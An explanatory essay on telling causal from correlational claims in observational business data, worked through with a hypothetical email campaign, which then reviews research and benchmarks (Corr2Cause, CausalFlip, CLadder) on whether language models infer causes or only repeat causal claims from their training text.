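# Can language models tell causal from correlational claims in observational business data?

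## What a causal claim says that a correlation does not

Companies now give language models their sales, customer and operations records and ask what the figures mean and what to do about them. Most of those figures show only what happened together. "Customers who use the app spend more" is a correlational claim, which the records can confirm or refute. "The app makes customers spend more" is a causal claim. It depends on what the same customers would have spent without the app, which no record contains. A company that acts on the causal claim when only the correlational one is true may pay for an app that doesn't increase spending.

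Most business records are observational data, meaning that they record what happened without anyone assigning the supposed cause at random. A retailer's purchase history is observational, while a website test that randomly assigns the page each visitor sees is an experiment. An intervention sets a variable to a value, which statisticians write as do(X = x), whereas an observation only finds that the variable has that value. A hotel observes a price when it notices that its rate was $200 on busy nights, and it intervenes when it fixes the rate at $200 for a month. In *Causal Inference*, a survey of the field, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define their subject as the study of what interventions bring about, and add that it needs assumptions that a study of associations does not. A hypothetical mailing campaign can show what those assumptions are.

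### One email and 10,000 customers

A shop has 4,000 loyal customers and 6,000 occasional ones. It sends a promotional email to 3,000 of the loyal customers and 1,000 of the occasional ones. Without the email, 30% of loyal customers buy something that week; with it, 32% do. For occasional customers, the rates are 5% and 7%. The true effect of the email is therefore an increase of 2 percentage points in both groups.

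| | Emailed | Bought | Rate | Not emailed | Bought | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3,000 | 960 | 32% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Occasional | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| All | 4,000 | 1,030 | 25.75% | 6,000 | 550 | 9.17% |

An analyst who has only the bottom row sees a gap of about 16.6 points. If the analyst treated that gap as the email's effect, they would conclude that the email caused about 663 of the 1,030 purchases, when it actually caused 80.

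The other 583 come from whom the team chose to write to. Three quarters of the emailed customers are loyal, so without any email they would have bought at a rate of 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 5% = 23.75%. Only a sixth of the remaining customers are loyal, and they bought at 9.17%. The raw gap splits accordingly:

16.6 = (25.75 − 23.75) + (23.75 − 9.17) = 2 + 14.6

The 2 is the effect of the email, and the 14.6 is a difference that existed between the two sets of customers before the email was sent.

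Loyalty is a confounder here, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that they move together. A causal graph shows variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In this case, arrows run from loyalty to the email, from loyalty to purchase, and from the email to purchase. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, draw an arrow wherever one variable is an input to the mechanism that determines another, and a dashed two-headed arrow wherever two variables share a hidden cause. Much of the content of such a graph lies in its missing arrows. For example, leaving out a two-headed arrow between email and purchase means asserting that no unrecorded factor affects both.

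Real campaigns are much like this one. Companies assign offers by rule, and *Causal Interventional Prediction System for Robust and Explainable Effect Forecasting* (2024) points out that this makes the customer features used in the rule confounders. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Marketing Interventions Using Propensity Score Methodology*, Rubin and Waterman (2006) studied a pharmaceutical company's records on about 250,000 doctors, some of whom its sales representatives had visited to promote a drug. Before the visits, these doctors were already writing about 50% more prescriptions than the others. Rubin and Waterman suspected that the pay scheme was the reason, since it may have rewarded representatives for the total prescriptions of the doctors they visited, whether or not the visits made any difference.

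Comparing each doctor's prescriptions before and after the visit would not have fixed the analysis. Rubin and Waterman imagine a Doctor A who writes 10 prescriptions in one period and 15 in the next whether or not he is visited, so the visit has no effect even though his prescriptions rise by half. Doctor B writes one prescription without a visit and five after one, so the visit causes four. The effect of a visit is the difference between what the same doctor would prescribe in the same period with the visit and without it, and the database always lacks one of those two numbers.

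### Three more ways for figures to move together

In reverse causation, the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. Hotpricing is the standard example. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, describes a data set in which room prices and occupancy rise together because hotels raise prices as they fill. A chain that read this as "higher prices fill rooms" and raised all its rates by 5% would not get the extra bookings it expected. Managers also raise prices in periods of high demand, which, according to *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, makes it much harder to estimate how customers respond to price. If a manager raises prices for an upcoming festival before any bookings arrive, the festival is a confounder. In practice, reverse causation and confounding often occur in the same data.

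Selection bias is a false or distorted association caused by which cases entered the data. A software company might have 1,000 subscribers, of whom half have a discount and half like the product, with no relation between the two. The 250 who have neither reason to stay cancel, and the company surveys the remaining 750. Of the 500 with a discount, half like the product; of the 250 without one, all do. The discount appears to make people like the product less, though it has no effect on their opinion. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, trace selection bias to this structure, in which the analysis is restricted by something that both variables (or their causes) influence. They note that it can also bias randomised experiments. The survey would have been just as misleading if the company had assigned the discounts at random.

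A spurious proxy is a variable that predicts the outcome only because it stands in for something else, and it stops working when that link changes. Athey gives the example of a program that recognises cats in videos partly by the pianos in them, because cats with pianos are common online. If videos of dogs playing pianos become popular, the program gets worse. Or suppose a lender finds that owners of a certain phone repay their loans more often. The phone stands in for income, but only until the maker brings out a cheap model. Borrowers can also break the link on purpose. Athey mentions credit scores computed from mobile-phone data, where an applicant who learns that visits to certain parts of a city count in his favour can go there. In the shop's records, the email is largely a proxy for loyalty.

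### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining.

Association is the level of seeing, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. The table directly gives a 25.75% probability that a customer bought if the shop picks her from its list and sees that she received the email.

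At the level of intervention, P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if we act to set x. An example is the share of people who will buy if the shop emails everybody. That share is 17%, as calculated below, and no row of the table shows it.

Counterfactual questions ask how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out under different conditions. For example, would a loyal customer who received the email and bought have bought without it? Even a perfect experiment can't answer this. It would show that loyal customers buy at 32% with the email and 30% without, but those rates have more than one possible explanation. If the email never puts anyone off, then 30 of every 32 emailed buyers would have bought anyway, and the email made the difference for the other two. But the rates would be the same if, out of every 100 customers, the email won over all 32 buyers and drove away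 30 others who would have bought without it. That is implausible, but we can rule it out only by common sense about emails, not from the purchase rates. Yang and Bareinboim make the general point that no randomised experiment can determine the probability that a person would have the outcome with the treatment and lack it without.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave the answers to questions at higher levels undetermined. They add that no amount of data or computing time will let someone who can only express claims at one level draw inferences about the next. Partial knowledge of the mechanism, such as a causal graph, can make those inferences possible when combined with the data.

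### From 16.6 points back to 2

In the email example the graph says that loyalty is the only thing behind both the email and the purchases. Under that assumption the adjustment formula turns observational rates into interventional ones:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here X is the email, Y is a purchase, z runs over the two kinds of customer, and Σ means "add up over". The formula weights the purchase rate within each kind of customer by that kind's share of all customers.

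- Email to everyone: 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 7% = 17%
- Email to no one: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

The difference is 2 points. The raw comparison used the same rates but the wrong weights. It weighted the emailed customers' rates by their own mix (75% loyal) and the other customers' rates by theirs (17% loyal), whereas the formula weights both by the mix in the whole customer base (40% loyal).

Hernán and Robins call this standardisation and prove that it gives the same result as inverse probability weighting, which weights each customer by one divided by the probability of getting the treatment she got. One in six occasional customers received the email, so each of the 70 who received it and bought counts six times, for 420 buyers. Three in four loyal customers received it, so each of the 960 who received it and bought counts one and a third times, for 1,280 buyers. The total is 1,700 buyers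 in 10,000, or 17%, the same as by standardisation.

Choosing z is harder than doing the arithmetic. Adjusting for every recorded variable that correlates with both email and purchase is a mistake, because some of those variables may be consequences of the email. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, so an automatic procedure would adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and adjusting for birthweight produces the absurd result that among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often. The shop would run a similar risk by adjusting for visits to its website that week, because the email works partly by sending people there. Correlations alone don't show whether a variable is a cause or a consequence of the email,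 so whoever chooses z has to know that already.

Even if the right z is recorded, the formula gives the effect of the email only if three conditions hold, which Hernán and Robins call exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Exchangeability requires that, among customers of the same kind, those who were emailed and those who were not would have bought at the same rate if they had received the same treatment. It fails if the team also favoured people who had filled a basket the day before when choosing whom to email. Positivity requires that each kind include both emailed and non-emailed customers. If the team had emailed all 4,000 loyal customers, the records would not show what loyal customers do without the email. Consistency requires that "the email" refer to one specific treatment. If some versions carried a coupon and others a picture of the new shop, the 2 points are not the effect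 of any particular email. The method also assumes that emailing one customer does not affect other customers, which is doubtful if people forward discount codes.

An analyst can check positivity by counting, but she cannot check exchangeability from the records, because she would need to know what emailed customers would have bought without the email. Recording more customer features makes exchangeability more plausible but cannot confirm it. Hernán and Robins call the conditions "often heroic".

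The company can avoid most of this by running a randomised experiment. If a random draw decides who gets the email, loyalty no longer affects who receives it. Apart from chance differences, 40% of the customers in each group are then loyal, and the unadjusted rates are 17% and 15%.

### Why more rows do not help

Identification means showing that a causal effect can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Athey frames it as whether one would eventually learn the answer with unlimited records of the same kind. Estimation comes after identification and means computing the effect and its uncertainty.

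Suppose the shop had never recorded which customers were loyal. It would know that 25.75% of the 4,000 emailed customers bought, compared with 9.17% of the others. Those figures are consistent with the true effect of 2 points. They are equally consistent with an effect of 16.6 points, if the team picked names at random, and with no effect, if the emailed customers would have bought at the same rate anyway. Data on ten million more customers would give the same two percentages and rule out none of these explanations, so the effect is not identified, however good the statistics are.

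Once loyalty is recorded and the assumptions hold, the effect is identified and only estimation remains. The estimate from the 10,000 customers is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7. (Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time.) With a million customers in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 2.2. The danger is that the interval for the raw gap narrows just as much, from 15.0–18.1 to 16.4–16.7, around a number about eight times the true effect. Hernán and Robins warn that the stated 95% confidence becomes increasingly overconfident as a study grows, because the interval reflects only chance and systematic bias does not shrink with size. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Athey as saying that "sometimes the answer's just not in the data," in response to the hope that a bigger machine will solve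 the problem.

### When a forecast is enough

None of this makes correlations useless. The shop's warehouse wants to know how many orders to expect next week, and if the marketing team keeps to its habits the answer is 1,580, whatever the reason people buy. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with someone in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both care about rain. Only the second needs to know whether the action changes it. In their notation the payoff π depends on an action X and an outcome Y, and a change in the action changes the payoff in two ways:

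dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the value of the action at a given outcome, which can be calculated from a forecast of Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. For the umbrella this effect is zero, because carrying one does not change whether it rains. Staffing the warehouse likewise requires only a forecast, but deciding whether to send the email, like deciding whether to do a rain dance, requires knowing whether the action changes the outcome.

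Businesses most often confuse correlation with causation when choosing whom to target. A model of purchase probability would rank the loyal customers, at 30%, above the occasional ones, at 5%, yet emailing a loyal customer adds no more sales than emailing an occasional one. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) notes that organisations routinely advertise to the people most likely to buy, assuming they are also the easiest to influence. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) compares acting where the baseline risk of an outcome is high with acting where the expected difference between acting and not acting is large.

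The second rule is right in principle, but it does not always lead to better decisions in practice. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reports that targeting by predicted outcome can work better than targeting by estimated effect when effects are hard to estimate precisely and are larger for people with higher predictions. Targeting by predicted outcome does badly in customer retention, where some offers drive people away. A predictive score may therefore be an adequate substitute for an estimated effect, but whether it is one in a given company is itself a causal question. The exceptions are systems whose rules are fully known. Hernán and colleagues observe that a program that predicts well at the board game Go also predicts what each possible move would lead to, because it has the rules and can play an unlimited number of games. A company has no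 complete set of rules for how its customers behave and cannot run unlimited trials on them.

### Scoring a forecast before and after the rule changes

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives one customer an 80% chance of buying and another 30%, and only the first buys, the score is ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Saying 50% for both would have scored 0.25. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts say they will, so that about 30% of the customers given a 30% chance buy. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between customers at all, by giving every customer the shop's overall rate of 15.8%.

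Suppose four forecasters make predictions about the shop's customers, first while the team targets loyal customers and then after it switches to emailing 4,000 people at random.

| Forecast for each customer | Brier score, targeted emails | Brier score, random emails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates: 25.75% if emailed, 9.17% if not | 0.1264 | 0.1380 |
| Interventional rates: 17% if emailed, 15% if not | 0.1315 | 0.1329 |
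| The overall rate of 15.8% for everyone | 0.1330 | 0.1330 |
| Rates by loyalty and email: 32%, 30%, 7% or 5% | 0.1165 | 0.1179 |

As long as the targeting rule stays the same, the email is a good predictor. The forecaster who relies on the recorded rates is calibrated, and she predicts better than the one who ignores the email or even the one who has the effect exactly right. Athey describes the same reversal for prices and sales. A model with the true causal effect fits new data of the old kind worse than a purely predictive model, and does better only when the company changes its prices. Anyone who chooses between the models by testing them on held-back records will therefore confidently choose the wrong one for the decision.

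Once the emails go out at random, customers to whom the first forecaster gives a 25.75% chance of buying buy only 17% of the time. Her forecasts are no longer calibrated, and she scores worse than the forecaster who ignores the email. The forecasts in the last row remain reliable under both rules because they account for loyalty, for which the email had been a proxy.

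## The view that language models repeat causal talk without inferring causes

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Like the forecaster who relied on the shop's recorded rates, it learns what tends to follow what, under whatever conditions produced the text. Sceptics think its statements about causes are forecasts of the same kind. In their view, the model writes that smoking causes cancer because people have often written that it does, without having inferred this from evidence about smokers.

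Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave this view its name in *Causal Parrots*. In their example, a researcher can measure altitude and temperature in many places and, with some assumptions, infer that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. She can also read this on Wikipedia. They argue that a language model gets its answer the second way, so it repeats its sources' errors as well as their correct claims.

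Zečević and colleagues also give the example that countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates (the correlation is 0.79). National wealth probably explains both. Anyone who writes this is stating a fact about an intervention, that getting a country to eat more chocolate will not increase its number of laureates. Across a large collection of text, such sentences correlate with questions about chocolate and prizes, and a model that learns the correlation will answer correctly. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that every correct causal answer from a language model comes about this way, because the fact was in the training text and reproducing it reduced the training error.

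Proving the conjecture would require finding the causal facts in the training text, showing that reproducing them was the best way to reduce error, and showing that models do give them as answers. Zečević and colleagues thought the first two infeasible, or nearly so, and tested only the third. Their evidence is mixed. Rewording a question changed the causal graph that GPT-3 produced. On 20 questions of the type "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. Zečević and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had trained on their questions, which were already online, though they called this speculation. They also discounted the high scores that Kıcıman and co-authors had reported on familiar pairs of causes and effects. Treating failures as parroting and successes as memorised answers makes the conjecture hard to disprove.

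### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The view draws theoretical support from the causal hierarchy theorem, in which Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observational data almost always leave the effects of interventions undetermined. For example, if the shop had never recorded which customers were loyal, its data would be consistent with an email that raised the purchase rate by 2 points, by 16.6 points or not at all.

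Zečević and colleagues write that the theorem seems to imply that no amount of scaling will make a model capable of causal inference. They add that the theorem applies when no causal assumptions are available, whereas text is full of them, in reports of randomised trials, engineering manuals and accounts of why a product launch failed. A model trains on "We sent the email to a random half of our customers and sales rose by 2 points" as it does on any other text, but the sentence reports the result of an intervention. The theorem therefore does not prevent a model from holding causal knowledge, though Zečević and colleagues object that holding such knowledge is not the same as inferring it.

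The theorem applies equally to models and people because it concerns what the data imply. A human analyst who has only those purchase rates can't infer more from them than a model can. Outside knowledge can help her, such as knowing that the marketing team writes mostly to loyal customers. A model could use the same knowledge if someone had told it or if it had read about similar campaigns. Unlike a model that answers a single question, the analyst can also have the next email sent to randomly chosen customers and observe the results.

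Under the less familiar second half of the theorem, correct causal assumptions do not determine the effects of interventions without correct observational data. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) base a criticism of language models on this point. They tested whether models know basic statistics about the American population, such as the share of men among computer science graduates, and the best model fell 83 points short of the optimal score. This is a good reason to distrust a model that estimates an effect from memory. It matters much less when a company supplies its own records, because the model then has the observational data.

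### Corr2Cause: a test without familiar facts

To separate inference from recall, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated more than 200,000 such questions by computer for Corr2Cause, a dataset introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question describes two to six variables named only by letters. The premise lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, either unconditionally or when other variables are held fixed (conditional independence). The model must judge whether a causal hypothesis follows from the premise.

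Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, give an item with five variables, A to E. The hypothesis is that A and C have at least one common effect. Four facts in the premise are enough to settle it:

- A and B are independent.
- B and D are independent once A and C are held fixed.
- D and E are independent once A and C are held fixed.
- C and E are independent once A and B are held fixed.

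Each of these rules out a direct arrow between its two variables. The other six pairs (A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D) stay correlated no matter which other variables are held fixed, so an arrow joins each pair. The remaining step is to find the direction of each arrow.

1. A and B are independent, yet arrows join both to C. If C caused either of them, A and B would correlate through C. Both arrows must therefore point into C.
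2. If D also caused C, then B and D would be two causes of C, and holding C fixed would make them correlate, just as surveying only the remaining subscribers linked the discount to liking the product. The premise rules this out, so C causes D.
3. If D caused A, the arrows would run in a circle from A to C to D and back to A. The benchmark excludes circles, so A causes D.

D is a common effect of A and C, and the answer is yes.

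Only one graph fits the premise here. Usually several do, and Jin and colleagues label a hypothesis "yes" only if it holds in all of them. If we know only that A correlates with B, then A may cause B or B may cause A, so the correct label for "A directly causes B" is "no". That label means that the claim doesn't follow from the premise, not that it is false. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a model avoids causal conclusions that the premise doesn't support.

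The deduction also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that every independence reflects the structure of the graph rather than a coincidence. Both assumptions are built into Corr2Cause, but nobody can guarantee that both hold for a company's records. The benchmark tests whether a model can reason from causal assumptions but doesn't test whether it can find them.

### From 29 to 85

About 15% of the test items have the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct (precision) with the share of items with the answer "yes" that it identifies (recall). Always answering "no" scores 0, and always answering "yes" scores 26.4.

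In 2023 GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.4. One version of GPT-3 answered "yes" to everything. Extra training on the benchmark's own items raised the best score to 94.7, but the same model fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses. When they instead renamed the variables in reverse alphabetical order, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, it fell to 67.9, and a trained GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0. Renaming variables doesn't change what causes what, so the models had learned a good deal about the phrasing of the items and much less about causes. At the time this was the best evidence that language models repeat causal talk without inferring causes.

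Later evidence points the other way. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models one question at a time through the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for the kind of deduction worked through above. Scores improved, and the method still worked when the variables were renamed and the problems reworded. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. It gave them the algorithm's steps first in a single prompt and then in four separate ones. Sun and colleagues compared giving the model the steps in a single prompt with having it first fill in a form describing the graph and then answer from that form.

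| Model | Year | F1, steps in one prompt | F1, in stages or with the graph written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-5.4-mini, so the best current models would probably score at least as high.

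The earlier sensitivity to renaming and rewording has also largely disappeared. In single runs with the steps in one prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original items, 72.3 with the variables renamed and 75.4 with the hypotheses reworded. Sun and colleagues also hid the premise and gave the model a different valid graph that reversed the right answer. The model reversed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. Memorised causal facts cannot explain this, because the variables in the items are only letters.

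Two results still favour the sceptics. The first is that a model reasoning in ordinary prose tends to fail when the reasoning gets long. On the five-variable item above, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters, lost track of the link between A and D, and wrongly answered no. On graphs with seven variables, it identified only 18% of the cases where the correct answer was yes, compared with about 72% on the standard test. Writing the graph down first raised this to 87%, so the problem seems to be mostly one of keeping track.

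The rise from 29 to 85 mixes better models with better instructions, because GPT-4 in 2023 had no algorithm in its prompt, while every model in the table did. When Sun and colleagues removed the algorithm and told Qwen3.5-27B only to produce a causal analysis, it scored 36.2. That is one run of one mid-sized model, but it suggests that much of the gain came from supplying the method. Carrying out a textbook procedure correctly on a new case is also most of what an analyst does with the PC algorithm, so following a supplied method is weak evidence that the models are only repeating what they were given. The practical worry is that a manager who pastes in a sales table will not paste in the algorithm as well.

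Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the failure is built into how these models learn. Their theorem covers any model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, with a limit on the size of the weights. Such a model must give nearly equal scores to nearly identical texts, and the descriptions of two rival causal graphs become more alike as the number of variables grows, so the model eventually can't tell the right graph from the wrong one. The theorem may be sound for such models, but it is doubtful that it describes current language models. To apply it to them, Roy and Parbhoo rely on a theory in which training hardly changes a network's internal features. Their prompting baseline is GPT-4's score of 29.1. Qwen3.5-27B reached 91.9 on seven-variable graphs without extra training or an outside solver, although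 software forced it to write the graph in a fixed format.

Their illustration is also faulty. It compares a chain (A → B → C) with a fork (A ← B → C), which they say need opposite labels although the premises are identical. But under Corr2Cause's rule, the same premise and hypothesis always get the same label. In their larger test, which has up to 24 variables, every correct answer is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would score 100%.

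### CausalFlip: similar questions with opposite answers

Corr2Cause removes familiar facts from the questions. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) keep the facts but try to make surface resemblance between questions misleading. They write pairs of questions about the same three events. One pair asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that answers a test question by recalling the most similar training question will get it wrong.

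A model could still answer the first form of question correctly by learning that the answer is always "no". To prevent this, half the pairs use events for which the answers are swapped. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during city budget week, and city budget week causes neither the practice nor the increase in speed.

Wang, Zhu and Li compared four versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the first no extra training, trained the second on questions and answers alone, and trained the third on written reasoning steps as well. For the fourth, they gradually stopped scoring the model on those steps, starting with the earliest words, hoping it would learn to answer without them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the base structure was a confounder, a chain or a common effect.

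| Training | Confounder | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Steps gradually dropped | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Wang, Zhu and Li then inserted an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model with written steps and 9.2 points for the model that had gradually dropped them. They conclude that written reasoning still relies on surface patterns, and that gradually dropping the steps reduces this reliance.

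CausalFlip is cleverly designed, but its results do not quite show that resemblance misled the model. A model that relied entirely on resemblance would score far below 50%, whereas training on answers alone barely changed accuracy. The small model learned almost nothing from the answers, rather than learning to rely on resemblance. The events are also everyday ones, so a model can pass by already knowing that monsoons cause traffic jams, which Zečević and colleagues would call recitation. CausalFlip shows that training on reasoning steps helps a small model apply what it knows, but it offers little evidence either way on whether larger models can infer a cause from data.

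### The same argument in business strategy

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg applied the argument to management in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI is backward-looking and imitative because it predicts from past data, whereas people form a causal theory of how something could work and then act on it, which produces new data. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the record was mostly failures, and a forecaster who relied on it would have predicted that the Wright brothers would fail. The brothers had a theory of what flight required and ran experiments to work out each part.

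*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science* on AI, accepts part of this argument. It lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, citing Felin and Holweg as well as McBride's "Mean Articulation Machines" from the same issue. But it also divides strategy into four levels, which helps to show where the argument applies. From lowest to highest, they are forecasting what happens if a trend continues, estimating the effect of a familiar action, judging an action that is new to the firm, and devising a causal model of something that doesn't yet exist. The Wright brothers' work belongs at the highest level. A company that asks whether its coupons raised sales is on the second level, where it needs a correct account of who got the coupons and why, not a new theory.

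The essay's main reply is that companies may not care how a model reasons. They will hand over decisions when they can verify good results, so AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The essay leaves open whether better performance will require better causal reasoning.

When a model is used to decide on actions, though, measuring its performance is itself a causal problem. The essay's example is DoorDash, a delivery company whose coupons correlate strongly with purchases but change the behaviour of only some customers. If the company judged a coupon-targeting model by how much the chosen customers bought, the model could score well by choosing people who were going to buy anyway. To find out whether the model works, the company has to withhold coupons from a random share of the customers it picks. The company can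 then ignore how the model reasons, because the causal inference comes from the experiment.

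## The view that language models hold causal knowledge that businesses can use

A company can use a model's causal claims if they are true and apply to its own case. The model need not have inferred them from evidence, just as a consultant need not have run the studies she cites. People who want to use language models for causal work can therefore accept much of the causal parrots argument. A model trained on thousands of accounts of price cuts, mailing campaigns and late deliveries may give the right answer about a new case even if it is only repeating what people wrote about old ones.

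Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan argued for this use in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), on the grounds that variable names and a description of the setting carry causal information that the numbers lack. Suppose a hotel has records of 100 nights. On 40 of them the rate was high and the hotel was full, on 40 the rate was low and rooms stood empty, and the other 20 split evenly between the two remaining combinations. The rate was therefore high on half the nights, and the hotel was full on half. If rates affect occupancy, a high rate gives an 80% chance of a full hotel and a low rate gives a 20% chance. If occupancy affects rates, a full hotel gives an 80% chance of a high rate and empty rooms give a 20% chance. Both readings reproduce the records exactly. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti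 and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that data on two correlated variables fit either causal direction equally well unless the analyst adds assumptions or asks an expert. But if the columns are labelled "room rate" and "occupancy", anyone who knows how hotels set prices can guess why the two move together.

Kıcıman and co-authors proposed using a language model as the domain expert. The model would suggest which variables cause which, along with possible confounders and likely mechanisms, and statistical methods would then be used for the rest of the analysis. The survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022) notes in a later update that earlier methods used the data values and ignored the descriptions of the variables. The main test used the Tübingen pairs, about a hundred pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which one causes the other. The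 best GPT model got 97% right in 2023, 13 points more than any earlier method. Models also scored 92% on what-if questions about everyday events, and 86% at judging whether an event in a short story was a necessary or sufficient cause.

Zečević and colleagues, who attribute such scores to recall, also note that the collection's creators do not guarantee that every listed direction is correct. A hotel that only wants the right causal direction has little reason to care whether the model recalled or inferred it.

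In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that training on text is itself a kind of causal inference. An experimenter changes one circumstance at a time and sees whether the result changes. Similarly, a model is trained on the same words in many contexts and has to learn which changes in context alter the next word and which do not. Pietsch adds that the structure learned this way matches the world only if the training text is suitable. That condition is hard to meet in business, where people write up successful campaigns more readily than failed ones.

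### Familiar graphs and new ones

Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, also worked on a much more cautious paper by Srivastava and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 the name of a standard causal graph and a list of its variables, but none of its arrows. GPT-4 filled in every arrow correctly for three small graphs that researchers have used since the 1990s, probably because it had memorised them.

The next tests used graphs from papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. One graph covers Alzheimer's disease and has 11 variables and 19 arrows. A method that builds a graph by questioning a language model had an F1 score of 0.54 on this graph, compared with 0.93 on a familiar graph of similar size. Feeding the model's graph into the PC algorithm, so that statistical tests on data could correct it, raised the score to 0.67.

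A score of 0.54 on an unfamiliar graph still reflects a good deal of causal knowledge. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version keeps any arrow that at least two of them drew, so some of the model's "errors" may be defensible. Srivastava and colleagues also observe that most studies mix well-known variables with new ones, and that a model could save time on the well-known ones even if it were only repeating memorized facts. Company records have the same mixture. A model's training data includes a lot about prices and seasons, but nothing about an "engagement score" that one firm's analysts invented last year.

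A language model's causal knowledge is more useful when the variables are clearly described. *DMCD* (2026) presents a system in which a model proposes a graph from descriptions of the variables. The paper checks for memorisation by replacing the descriptions in one dataset with neutral names such as X₁ and X₂, and concludes that the system had been interpreting the descriptions, not recalling the published graph. A company that exports its data with cryptic column headings therefore loses most of what the model could contribute.

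### CLadder: the graph comes with the question

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin (who also led Corr2Cause) and others released in 2023, tests a different skill. Each question describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words and has a yes-or-no answer. A typical question could be based on the shop's email campaign. Loyalty affects both who gets the email and who buys, and 40% of customers are loyal. Loyal customers buy at 32% with the email and 30% without it, and occasional customers at 7% and 5%. Would emailing everyone increase purchases? The model should apply the adjustment formula, find that 17% of customers would buy with the email and 15% without it, and answer yes.

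The dataset has 10,112 questions across Pearl's three levels, according to *CRAwDAD* (2025). Some versions contradict common sense, for example by having the full moon affect vaccination rates, and others use invented words, so that knowledge of the world can't help.

CLadder provides the causal graph, so it doesn't test the part of the job that companies find hardest. A marketing team has to work out the graph itself. Someone has to suspect that loyalty matters, find out whether the records contain it, and decide whether anything else influenced who got the email. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) makes the same criticism of a family of benchmarks, which measure how accurately a model calculates an answer when the question already contains all the information it needs.

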